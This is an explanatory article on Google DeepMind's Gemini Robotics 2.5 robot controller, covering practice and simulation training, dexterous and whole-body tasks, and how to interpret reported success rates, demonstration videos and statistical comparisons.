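The CLIFT results may not carry over to new arrangements of the objects. The team used six fixed starting layouts for box packing, ten for cup insertion and five for plate handover. This made comparisons between models fair, but the robot practised on the same layouts the team used to test it. In plate handover, the 100 attempts averaged 20 per layout. The 96% success rate shows that the robot had learned to handle those five layouts, but it might do worse with the plate in a new position.

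π0.5 started with lower success rates than On-Device and gained less from practice on two of the three tasks. Its failures were a clear case of drift. When the bottle slipped from the robot's hand and fell over, π0.5 often continued the insertion with an empty hand. On-Device was more likely to notice the failed grasp and try again.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for π0.5. It lists final rates of 56% for cup insertion and 30% for plate handover, but the text also gives 46% for both tasks. On-Device performs far better than π0.5 on either set of figures.

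The team also tried a version of π0.5 with changes to the network that let the labels influence its movements more directly. On-Device still did better, even though DeepMind's service doesn't allow such changes to it. Chen and colleagues think its broader pretraining is the reason, but the two models also differ in design and size, and the study couldn't separate the effects of these differences. The study also wasn't independent of DeepMind, since two of its authors work there.

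### What Gemini 4 Argon contributed

Practice on a real robot is slow, and a clumsy attempt can break something. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, released in late September, to move some of the work onto computers. The company says Argon created virtual practice spaces from a single camera view and analyzed replays of failures. According to Dotson, DeepMind says Argon's capabilities let robots learn a wider range of skills with 2.5 and learn them faster.

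*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) demonstrated similar uses of Argon a month before DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon can simulate a scene from a robot's camera feed, first-person video filmed by a human, or a sketch on paper.

A useful simulation needs data on each object's shape, weight and friction, and on how its moving parts connect. A camera can't measure weight or friction, and one view doesn't show the back of an object, so the model has to estimate whatever is missing. If it underestimates the friction of a bracket, for example, the robot may learn to grip harder than necessary.

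Rao's example was a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin with moving parts, and Boston Dynamics' Spot used it to practise balancing on three legs so that it could press the pedal with the fourth. The real Spot then stepped on the pedal and dropped a drinks can into the open bin. Argon itself controlled Spot in this demonstration, so it shows how simulated practice can work but doesn't measure how much Argon helped 2.5.

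Argon can also label recordings after the event, which Rao calls hindsight labelling. If a robot was supposed to put a cup on a shelf but left it on the table, the recording can be relabelled as a correct example of putting a cup on a table. Argon can also estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment, as the scoring model did in CLIFT.

Dotson doesn't report how much of the gains in success rate and speed came from Argon. Some may have come from new data or changes to the controller. To isolate Argon's effect, DeepMind could train the same controller with and without its help, a comparison like the one it used to measure motion transfer. Rao reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space. This score suggests that Argon understands scenes well, but the test doesn't measure how well a robot trained with Argon's help performs.

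DeepMind already ran more than 90% of its test attempts in MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator, while developing version 1.5. It matched the look and physics of the simulated scenes to real ones, and found that simulated tests ranked versions of the controller in much the same order as tests on real robots did. Developers could therefore use simulation to choose the better of two versions, but the simulated success rates could still be wrong. For example, two versions might succeed 90% and 80% of the time in simulation, but only 60% and 50% on a real robot.

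### Demonstrations, real practice or simulation

| Method | Main costs | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Time for an operator and a robot | On-Device succeeded 53–93% of the time after two hours per task | Few examples of recovery |
| Practice on the real robot | Robot time, resetting the scene, possible damage | The same model reached 96–100% after two cycles | Practice and tests used the same layouts |
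| Practice in simulation | Computing power and building an accurate scene | No separate figure for 2.5 | Real objects may behave differently |

The CLIFT results don't prove that practice is better than more demonstrations, because the team didn't train a version on additional demonstrations that took as much time as the practice. If each attempt took a minute, including resetting the objects, 200 attempts would take more than three hours, which is longer than the original demonstrations took. Three more hours of demonstrations might also have raised the success rate, especially if the operator had included recoveries.

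Practice needs less skilled labour than demonstrations do. An operator has to control every movement of a demonstration, whereas during practice a person mainly resets the scene and watches for danger. But World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) points out that each new task or environment can still require a great deal of manual work. World Labs, which builds simulated worlds, proposes simulation as the solution. Chen and colleagues also describe practice on real robots as costly and a safety concern, and hope to replace some of it with a model that predicts the outcome of each movement.

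Developers can combine demonstrations with practice. Demonstrations are a good start because a robot that can barely do a task has few successes to learn from when it practices. π0.5 began with a 5% success rate on plate handover and reached only 30% after two cycles of practice, while On-Device began at 53% and reached 96%. Once a robot can do the basic task, practice exposes it to the errors that its own movements cause.

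Simulation is most useful when mistakes would be dangerous or expensive, or when the robot needs to practise with many layouts. A computer can move a virtual plate to a thousand positions without anyone resetting it. Rigid parts such as metal brackets are relatively easy to simulate because they keep their shape. Ribbon and plastic bags are harder because they bend and fold in ways that depend on small details of the material, so a robot may need more practice with real ones.

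## Tying bows, using pipettes and handling flexible objects

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on tying a bow on a gift box, moving liquid with a pipette and serving food with tongs, 宋 reports. The robots also folded trousers and hung up a cardigan.

Success rates for four such tasks appear in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
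|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Neither 智东西 nor 宋 gives a success rate for tying a bow or pipetting, or says how long each task took. For speed, both give only the overall gain. 智东西 names two of the robots that the model can control, Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and a Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers, but doesn't say which of them did which task.

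### Tying a ribbon

To tie a bow, a robot has to make a loop and hold it, wrap the other end of the ribbon around it, push a second loop through the gap and pull both loops tight. Pulling too gently leaves the bow loose, while pulling too hard makes a loop slip back through and undoes the bow.

The ribbon changes shape as the robot ties it. A rigid box has six degrees of freedom, but a ribbon can bend anywhere along its length. Even a crude model that treats it as 20 short, stiff pieces, with joints that bend and twist, has 44 degrees of freedom. The cameras can't track all of them because the fingers and the upper loops hide part of the ribbon. Moving one end also shifts the rest, so the robot has to keep updating its movements.

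Untying a bow is much easier than tying one, because pulling a free end usually undoes it, whatever the shape of the loops. The 70% success rate for untying is therefore a poor guide to tying, which probably fails more often.

### Using a pipette

A typical laboratory pipette has a plunger at the top and a disposable plastic tip at the bottom. The user presses the plunger until it meets resistance, dips the tip a few millimetres into the liquid and slowly releases the plunger to draw the liquid up. To empty the pipette, the user presses the plunger past the point of resistance, which pushes out the last drop.

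To use a pipette, the robot has to control a tip that may be 20 cm from its grip. Tilting the pipette by two degrees then moves the tip about 7 mm, enough to miss a narrow tube. The robot's fingers don't touch the tip, so they can sense contact with the tube only through the body of the pipette. Cameras can help, but clear plastic and clear liquid are hard to see in images. The plunger is also difficult, since a person finds its first stop by feeling the resistance increase.

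The difficulty also depends on what DeepMind counted as success. Moving some liquid from one container to another is far easier than moving exactly 100 microlitres, which is what a laboratory would need. 宋 doesn't specify the accuracy or the type of pipette. A dropper with a rubber bulb would be easier to use than a pipette with a plunger.

### Serving food with tongs

A robot serving a pastry with tongs has to squeeze hard enough to hold it without crushing it. The two ends of the tongs press on opposite sides of the pastry, and friction at both has to support its weight. For a 60-gram pastry and a friction coefficient of 0.4, each end must press with at least 0.06 × 9.8 ÷ (2 × 0.4), or about 0.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a large egg. The upper limit depends on the pastry, and a flaky one may break under slightly more force.

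The robot can't measure this force directly from its grip on the handles, because the resistance there comes from both the pastry and the tongs' spring. But the cameras can show how far the tongs have closed. If the pastries are all about the same size, closing the tongs to the same width will work almost every time.

This may help explain the 100% success rate, the highest of the four. Tongs also suit a simple gripper, because they only need to open and close. If the Franka Duo did this task, the result is evidence of good tool use but not of skill with a five-fingered hand.

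### Folding and hanging clothes

Cloth poses the same problem as ribbon, but across a surface. Before folding trousers, the robot has to find the waistband and the ends of the legs, which may lie under other fabric. It then has to pick up the right number of layers. If it grips only one layer of a leg instead of two, it pulls the trousers out of shape, and a crooked first fold makes the next one harder.

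To hang a cardigan, the robot has to get both ends of the hanger into the shoulders while the sleeves swing. The first shoulder can slide off while the robot works on the second.

A roboticist who commented online on Google DeepMind's July results argued that folding T-shirts successfully 90% of the time is easy if the cloth hangs still, because software can look for the corners and bring them together. Folding them quickly or succeeding 99% of the time is much harder, the roboticist said. Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeds less than half the time when folding trousers, well below that 90%, although the roboticist's figure was for T-shirts.

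### What version 2 could do in July

Google DeepMind published success rates for individual tasks when it released Gemini Robotics 2. According to gmagazine, the same trained model controlled both robots, so the differences between them don't come from separately trained models.

| Robot and end effector | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
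| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Kitting with various tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

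humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the same results for the hands. DeepMind itself commented that handling objects with several fingers "remains challenging".

The robot does much better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in because the socket's thread keeps the bulb straight as it comes out, so the hand only has to turn it and take a new grip. To screw a bulb in, the hand has to line it up with the socket and keep it straight until the threads engage, because a tilted bulb jams.

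All five success rates for the hands are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If DeepMind made 25 attempts, a measured rate of 36% would be compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 55%, and a measured rate of 92% with a true rate of about 75% to 98%. The difference between screwing and unscrewing would still be clear, but the other four tasks would be too close to rank.

The July and November dustpan results are hard to reconcile. In July, version 2 succeeded 32% of the time with a dustpan. In November, 智东西 reported a 0% success rate for the earlier model at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, compared with 52% for version 2.5. If the earlier model was version 2, DeepMind must have changed something about the test, such as the robot, the objects or the definition of success. 智东西 doesn't report results for the bulb and bag tasks, so it is unclear whether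 version 2.5 is better at them.

### Hands or grippers

The grippers did better than the hands on most of the July tasks, but DeepMind didn't report results for both on the same task. Sealing a bag is a different problem from inserting a part, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from using grippers instead of hands. A fair comparison would give both robots the same objects and the same amount of training data.

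Part of the gap probably arises because a pair of SharpaWave hands has 44 degrees of freedom, while a pair of grippers has two. An operator recording demonstrations has to guide all those finger joints, and the fingers often hide the object from the cameras. *gmagazine* reports that DeepMind lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a weakness of On-Device 2.

Grippers also have a long record in factories. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that two-fingered grippers date from the mid-1960s and are still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

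A robotic hand can use things made for people. It can hold a pipette in its fingers and press the plunger with its thumb, whereas a two-fingered gripper would need a second arm or a motorised pipette. A hand can also turn an object within its grip, while a gripper usually has to put the object down and pick it up again. A gripper is usually the better choice if a robot handles the same few parts all day, but a hand makes more sense when the tools and objects keep changing, provided the controller can use it reliably.

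### The argument about touch

Brooks argues that robots won't learn human dexterity from video and teleoperation because these leave out most of what people feel. Many robotics companies hope that machine learning, given enough recordings, will succeed with handwork as it has with speech, images and text. Brooks points out that in those earlier cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the important information. Speech software, for example, divides sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from decades of research on telephone calls. There is no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and collecting more recordings won't help if they lack the right information.

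His most vivid evidence comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which a camera would probably miss.

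Teleoperation adds little of this information. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that operators usually can't feel the force at the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Holson estimates that the movements are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, where the operator can see whether the grip is good.

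DeepMind's results only partly fit this argument. Folding trousers should depend less on touch than most handwork, yet it had the lowest success rate of the four tasks in November, while using tongs on a fragile pastry had the highest. Missing touch data can't be the only obstacle, and the difficulty of tracking the shape of cloth may be just as serious. The bulb results fit better, since a person screwing in a bulb can feel whether the thread has caught, but poor alignment could also explain them.

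Robot recordings also contain more information about force than Brooks's argument implies. When an operator closes a robot's fingers around a bottle, the commanded position may be slightly past the surface of the glass. The fingers stop at the surface, and the gap between the commanded and actual positions indicates how hard the motors are pushing. A model that learns to give the same commands will make the robot squeeze about as hard. Videos of people don't include this information about force.

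DeepMind's controllers may rely on such indirect clues. *gmagazine* lists the inputs to On-Device 2 as text, images and proprioception (information about the robot's own body, such as joint positions), but not touch. Gemini Robotics 2.5 may take different inputs, and a hand can have touch sensors that the controller doesn't use.

Success rates alone can't show how much the lack of touch affects performance. Losing touch made the woman with numb fingertips slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. A robot may also compensate by trying again whenever its cameras show a mistake, as the robot in the CLIFT study learned to do. To measure the effect, DeepMind would need to publish how long each task took and how many grasps failed along the way. It could also run the same controller with and without touch data.

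Brooks also warns that a robot hand may do one task well in a video and fail at anything slightly different. Holson has proposed harder challenges, such as hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button. The 62% success rate with a cardigan is progress towards this, but 智东西 doesn't say how the cardigan was arranged at the start or whether the robot had practised with the same one.

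Some researchers are trying to collect the missing data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about 10 cm from the operator's hand. The robot's fingers copy the operator's and record what they touch, while the operator feels some of the force through the device's joints.

Predictions about how soon robots will become dexterous differ widely. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, who that March had called the remaining gap in robotics "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells technology for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

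Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said in July that true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rao added that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Parada likewise said DeepMind was still working towards human-level dexterity.

Less than four months later, the product page published with Parada's announcement of version 2.5 advertised "human-level dexterity". The published results don't support that description, because version 2.5 fails to fold trousers 60% of the time, whereas an adult who has done it before will almost never fail.

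### How to read a demonstration video

Companies choose which attempts to show, so a video of a robot tying a bow proves only that it succeeded once. Google DeepMind gave screwing in a light bulb as an example of version 2's dexterity, although the robot had succeeded in only 36% of its tests. At that rate, the chance of filming at least one success in five attempts is 89% (1 − 0.64⁵).

Sped-up video can make a slow robot look quick. A 15-second clip labelled "4×" shows a minute of work. If there is no label, viewers can judge the speed from people walking in the background or liquid being poured. DeepMind's July clips of robots using On-Device 2 ran at various speeds, so viewers can't compare the robots just by watching the clips side by side.

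The difficulty of handling a flexible object depends as much on its starting position as on the movement required. A ribbon that lies straight under the box, with both ends spread out, is much easier to tie than one from a tangled pile. Trousers laid flat are easier to fold than trousers straight from a dryer. Several clips of the same task can show whether the objects always start in the same place.

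Cuts in a video can hide failures and help from people. A robot that completes each step of a three-step task 70% of the time will finish the whole task in about 34% of attempts, but an editor can join successful takes of each step into what looks like one smooth performance. Someone may also have straightened the ribbon or moved the box between shots. One Reddit user responded to Google DeepMind's July videos by asking for long, continuous shots instead of five-second clips.

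It also helps to check how the clip ends, since a bow may fall apart when someone lifts the box, and a pipette may have delivered the wrong amount of liquid. Viewers should look for a statement that the robot was autonomous, because a teleoperated robot can look the same on video.

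## Walking while handling objects

Handling objects is harder when the robot also has to walk. A humanoid's cameras and hands sway with its body at every step, and anything it picks up changes its balance. Before July 2026, DeepMind's controllers moved mainly the upper body, which avoided most of this problem.

A small movement of the body can spoil a grasp. If a humanoid leans forward two degrees from the ankles, shoulders 1.4 metres above the floor move forward nearly 5 cm, and the hands go with them, far enough to miss the handle of a mug. The camera also moves and tilts, so a stationary mug appears in a different part of the image, and the controller has to allow for this when it aims the hand.

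Reaching and lifting in turn disturb the robot's balance. A robot can stand still only while its centre of mass, the average position of all its weight, is above the area its feet cover. If a 75 kg robot, about the listed weight of Apollo 2, holds a load of *m* kilograms at a distance *d* in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by *m* × *d* ÷ (75 + *m*). A 2 kg watering can held 50 cm away moves it by 1.3 cm, which the robot can easily correct for. A 25 kg load, the listed maximum for Apollo 2, moves it by 12.5 cm at the same distance, almost as far as from the middle of a 26 cm foot to the toes. The robot then has to lean back, which moves the camera and hands again.

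During each step, the robot has to balance on one foot. Its weight shifts from side to side, and a can in its hand will swing too unless the arm compensates.

### A separate controller for balance

Engineers usually deal with this by adding a balance controller beneath the vision-language-action model. Chen and colleagues used this arrangement on the Unitree G1 in the CLIFT study. Each action chunk covers 1.6 seconds and contains target angles for the arm and hand joints, but for the legs it contains only a walking speed, forwards or sideways, and a direction to face. The balance controller works out the footsteps and turns everything into commands for the individual joints.

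A robot walking at half a metre per second covers 80 cm in those 1.6 seconds, before the model reads new images. The model has to slow the robot down well before it reaches a table, or set the stopping point from an image taken most of a metre away. A stumble needs a much faster response. *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another layered system for the G1, with a balance controller that runs 50 times a second. Such controllers can be small and fast because they use the robot's joint positions and tilt rather than camera images.

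Engineers train the networks that control the robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. In a simulator, virtual robots try to follow movement targets, many of which come from recordings of people. A robot scores well for staying close to the target and badly for falling, and training adjusts the network towards movements that score well. Falls in a simulator do no damage, so the network can learn from a very large number of them.

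Lu and colleagues also pushed the simulated robot's torso and hands with random forces to prepare it for jobs such as opening a door, which pushes back. They gave it extra practice at postures that are rare in recordings of people. Their balance controller followed the same commands more accurately than the others they tested, and the robot completed more tasks with it.

DeepMind has not described such a controller for Apollo 2 in its July announcement or on its product page for version 2.5. The advertised control "from feet to fingertips" could mean that one network commands every joint or that the model sends targets to a separate balance controller. The second is more likely, because a large model that outputs movements a second or two at a time would react too slowly to catch a stumble. DeepMind also gained experience with this layered design in the CLIFT study. But Apollo 2 would need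 more commands than the G1 had in that study, which specified only walking speed and direction and so could not make the robot crouch.

### Carrying a watering can to a low shelf

DeepMind demonstrated whole-body control in July with a household chore, instructing Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". According to Parada, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin.

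The robot has to stop close enough to the table to reach the can without leaning too far, but not so close that its arms hit the edge. Once it lifts the can, it has extra weight to balance, and the can may block part of the camera's view. At the shelves, the robot has to bend its hips and knees while holding the can out. Bending moves its hips back and reaching moves its weight forward, so it has to coordinate the two movements. If it stops 10 cm too far from the shelves, it has to lean further when balancing is hardest.

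DeepMind did not publish a success rate for this chore, but it measured how often version 2 could pick up objects using the whole body. With hands made by Inspire, Apollo 2 picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time, humanoid.guide reports. DeepMind described its whole-body results as "medium to high".

These percentages are consistent with 38 attempts each for the shelf and the table, and 35 for the floor. With so few attempts, the difference between the shelf and the table could be due to chance, but the difference between the shelf and the floor is probably real. Reaching the floor requires the deepest crouch, which may explain the lower rate.

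If the 68.4% rate applied to the watering can, the robot would finish the chore on its first try at most about two times in three, and less often if it sometimes failed to walk to the shelves or put the can in the bin.

### What version 2.5 adds

DeepMind says on the product page accompanying Parada's announcement that version 2.5 adjusts the robot's centre of gravity as it moves. The robot can therefore step, squat and bend towards an object instead of reaching from a fixed stance. Version 2 could already walk and crouch, and the page gives no success rates for these movements, so it is unclear how much they have improved. The July figures for picking up objects are still the best guide to whole-body work, although they come from the older model.

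In July, Parada wrote that the robots had "more to advance in movement speed", and The Next Web noted that they paused to work out moves that people make without thinking. The 20% to 30% gain in speed that DeepMind reports for version 2.5 would shorten a one-minute job to between 46 and 50 seconds. But neither 凤凰网 nor Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports how many of the test tasks involved walking, so the gain may come mostly from handling objects faster.

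The Mercedes-Benz trial doesn't show whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control a robot that walks while handling objects. Version 2.5 controlled the factory robots' arms and hands, and neither outlet mentions walking. The robots probably stood at a station, since they could move brackets from a bin to a container without walking.

Neither outlet says whether the robots had legs or wheels. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance whenever it reaches into a bin, even if it never takes a step. The 96% success rate would therefore be stronger evidence of whole-body control if the robots had legs.

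### One network for the whole body

Separate commands for the arms and legs make it harder to coordinate them. People often take a small step or bend a knee as they reach. *HUGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to choose the movement of the whole body at once. Each network outputs 64 numbers that encode a movement of the arms, torso and legs together, plus a signal to open or close each hand. A separate balance controller called SONIC, which other researchers had already trained, decodes the numbers into joint commands.

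Liu and colleagues tested three types of network on HumanoidArena, a set of simulated tasks for humanoids. After training on 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, the networks succeeded 55% to 60% of the time on average. These results don't include the extra training on first-person human recordings that the team tried later.

Coordinating the whole body evidently did not make handling objects easy. The network with the lowest average succeeded 68% of the time across four tasks that included opening a door and sitting on a sofa, but only 38% of the time across the three tasks centred on objects, one of which it failed on every attempt.

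HITCH separates the decisions more clearly. A general vision-language model chooses explicit commands, such as pelvis height, torso lean, the path of each hand and where to walk. Conventional software combines these commands into one movement for the balance controller to follow. The model can also select a point in the image and get its position in space from a depth camera. Lu and colleagues trained the model on simulated examples of five basic tasks, including carrying a box and opening doors.

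The model completed 42.5% of attempts at the HumanoidArena tasks without any examples of them. On SIMPLE, another set of simulated humanoid tasks, it completed 51%, which rose to 95% when the team added five examples of each task to its training.

The two HumanoidArena results aren't directly comparable, because the HUGE networks had demonstrations of the tasks, while HITCH had a depth camera. But HITCH's results on SIMPLE show that a robot can learn new whole-body tasks from very few examples if it already has suitable commands and basic skills. The drawback is that HITCH's model spends seconds on each decision and can't check the scene again until the robot has finished the command. HUGE's networks output about a second of movement at a time, but they only open and close the hands, which would waste most of the abilities of a 22-degree-of-freedom hand.

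Lu and colleagues also tried their model on a real G1 without training it on any real recordings. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts at carrying a box and 6 of 10 attempts at walking to a goal. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate for carrying could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

### How failures show

When a walking robot misses a grasp, the cause may be an error in its walking. If the robot walks 5% more slowly than the controller commanded, it will end a planned 3-metre walk 15 cm short of its target. A heading error of three degrees over the same distance puts it 16 cm to one side. On video, either error may look like a grasping error, because the fingers close beside the object.

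New camera images can reveal the error, and a few small steps can correct it. Relying on measurements taken before the walk is a greater danger. Lu and colleagues note that after a walk, the robot knows only roughly how far it has moved, so it has to measure the positions of objects again. When they removed the model's ability to measure positions, its success rate on SIMPLE fell from 51% to 2.8%.

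After every command, HITCH also reports where each part of the body should be and where it is. A difference can show that a shelf has blocked the hand or that the robot hasn't crouched low enough, even if the camera can't see the problem. Some mistakes, such as knocking the object off the table, can't be corrected.

A robot that is losing its balance may first take a quick extra step or suddenly swing its arms. Even if it stays upright, the movement can pull its hand away from the object. If it falls, the job ends, and the robot may be damaged or may hurt someone.

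Liu and colleagues found that overheated joints could shut the G1 down while they were recording demonstrations. Holding a crouch puts a constant load on the knee motors, so working at a low shelf for long periods could be especially demanding. A legged robot may also collapse if its motors lose power.

### Legs or wheels

On a flat factory floor, wheels avoid most of these problems. A wheeled base 70 cm long can stay upright with its motors off. The 25 kg load in the earlier example would shift the centre of mass by 12.5 cm on a robot of the same weight, well short of the 35 cm from the middle of the base to its edge. A wheeled robot also doesn't sway from foot to foot, so its camera and shoulders are steadier while the arms work. A lifting column can lower the upper body to a shelf, so the robot doesn't have to crouch.

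A fixed base is even simpler, because engineers can measure its position relative to the bin once and reuse that measurement. Brooks, who has a commercial interest in wheeled robots, expects future humanoids to have wheels instead of feet.

The argument for giving robots legs is that people have designed the world for human bodies. Parada argues that robots need to reach, bend and balance in tight, cluttered spaces. A robot with legs can climb stairs, step over a cable and stand in a gap too narrow for a stable wheeled base, so a company may not have to rearrange a workplace before using the robot there.

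This argument is stronger for homes than for car plants, where carts and forklifts already need flat floors. Legs add little if a robot only sorts brackets at one station, but they would be more useful if it also had to carry the full container up a step or between closely spaced racks.

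## Testing the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks

The bow-tying, pipetting and serving with tongs belong to a set of more than 200 tasks on which DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with real objects. 凤凰网 classes the results as laboratory data, which separates them from the factory trial. Published accounts of the evaluation leave out several things that affect how much the reported gains mean:

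- The tasks. Only five of the 200 or more have published success rates.
- The baseline. 凤凰网 refers to an earlier baseline and 宋 to the previous model, but neither names Gemini Robotics 2, whose July dustpan result doesn't match the baseline's.
- The robot used for each task.
- The number of attempts at each task.
- The scoring, including any time limit and whether a person could help.
- Novelty. The model may have trained on the same tasks, or even on the same pair of trousers.

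### What "up to 100%" and "up to 30%" mean

News reports differ on how much success rates and speed improved. According to 宋, success rates rose by as much as 100% on some tasks and speed by as much as 30%. 凤凰网 reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and speed by 20% to 30%. The ranges are more informative because they imply that success rates rose by at least 30% on every type of task, while "as much as 100%" could be true even if most tasks had not improved.

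The 100% figure most likely means that the average success rate for one type of task doubled. It can't be the largest gain on a single task, because the success rate for picking up pastries with tongs rose twentyfold, from 5% to 100%. It is also unlikely to mean 100 percentage points, because the earlier model would have had to fail every attempt at a whole type of task and the new one would have had to succeed every time.

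If this reading is right, the earlier model averaged no more than 77% on any type of task. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by 30% must have started at 77% or lower, and one that doubled must have started at 50% or lower. The five tasks with published rates, on which the earlier model scored between 0% and 5%, must be among those that improved most.

The second figure refers to speed, although the blog of the hosting company Donweb describes it as a 20% to 30% improvement in "task completion", which could suggest that the robots finished more tasks. A robot that works 30% faster finishes a one-minute job in about 46 seconds, compared with 42 seconds if it took 30% less time.

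The comparison could also be unfair to the new model if DeepMind timed only successful attempts. For example, the old model might have succeeded only when the ribbon lay straight, while the new one also managed tangled ribbons, which take longer. Those harder attempts would raise only the new model's average time.

Successes per hour would combine the gains in speed and success rate in one number. A robot that makes one attempt a minute and succeeds half the time completes 30 jobs an hour. If it becomes 25% faster and its success rate rises to 75%, it completes about 56, ignoring the time needed to reset the objects.

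### Relative and absolute gains

A rise from 4 successes in 10 attempts to 8 in 10 is a relative gain of 100%, because successes have doubled, and an absolute gain of 40 percentage points. The same results can rank very differently under the two measures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the smaller controller released in July, compares the first and second On-Device models on two robots that were new to both, the SO101 arm and a two-armed robot from Dexmate. The table gives the models' success rates after the largest amount of training.

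| Comparison | Old | New | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 100% | 67% |
| On-Device 1 and 2, SO101 | 6.7% | 53.3% | 47 points | 700% | 50% |
| On-Device 1 and 2, Dexmate | 33.3% | 75.6% | 42 points | 127% | 63% |
| Folding trousers, version 2.5 | 0% | 40% | 40 points | undefined | 40% |
| Invented example | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 1% | 50% |

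The absolute gains on the two robots are almost the same, but the relative gain is more than five times as large on the SO101 because the first model hardly ever succeeded with it. Relative gains therefore look most impressive where the first model was worst. When its success rate was zero, as it was for folding trousers, the relative gain is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

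Both measures make progress look small near the top of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one point, but it halves the number of mistakes someone has to fix. Factory staff would notice that more than a laboratory robot's rise from 10% to 20%. Reports of an improvement are clearest when they give both success rates and the number of attempts, because readers can then calculate any of these measures.

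### How many attempts a comparison needs

With ten attempts for each model, even a doubling of the success rate can be luck. Suppose the old model succeeds 4 times and the new one 8 times. If the two models were equally good, the 12 successes would be equally likely to fall on any 12 of the 20 attempts, which gives 125,970 possible combinations. The old model has four successes or fewer in 10,695 of these, so a difference at least this large in the new model's favour would occur by chance 8.5% of the time, and one in either direction 17% of the time.

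This calculation is a two-sided Fisher's exact test, and the 17% is its p-value, usually written as 0.17. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as reasonable evidence of a real difference. At the same success rates, the p-value would fall to about 0.02 with 20 attempts each and below 0.01 with 25.

Smaller gains take far more attempts to confirm. A team would need about 170 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, a relative gain of 30%.

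The success rates give some indication of how many attempts DeepMind made. A rate of 5% on the pastry task, rounded to a whole number, requires at least 19 attempts if each one simply passes or fails. With that many attempts, a rise from 5% to 100% is too large to be chance. The improvement in folding trousers is less clear, because a 40% success rate is possible with only ten attempts. A rise from 0 to 4 successes in 10 attempts gives a p-value of 0.09, while a rise from 0 to 8 in 20 gives 0.003. All the success rates in the On-Device comparison fit 45 attempts, which would be enough to show that On-Device 2 was better on both robots.

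An average over many tasks is more reliable than the result for any one task. If one type of task contained 50 tasks and DeepMind made ten attempts at each, the average would rest on 500 attempts per model. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% would then be about five times the typical error due to chance.

Testing two models on 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task for each model, would take 4,000 attempts. At two minutes per attempt, including the time to put everything back, that would be about 133 hours of robot time. A team with a fixed number of hours has to choose between testing many tasks roughly and testing a few precisely.

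### Why the best of 200 results is misleading

The more tasks a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large gain by luck. Suppose two models each succeed half the time on every one of 200 tasks. If each model attempts each task ten times, the second would beat the first by 40 percentage points or more on about 12 tasks. It would have a 69% chance of winning at least one task by 60 points or more. If a company published only that result, the second model would look much better than the first even though it had not improved.

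This problem remains even when the improvements are real. If every task truly improved by 20 points, some would show gains of 50 points and others would appear to get worse, and the tasks at the top of the list would mostly be those where luck helped. A team can correct for this by choosing its best tasks from one set of attempts and measuring them again with new attempts, which usually gives a lower result.

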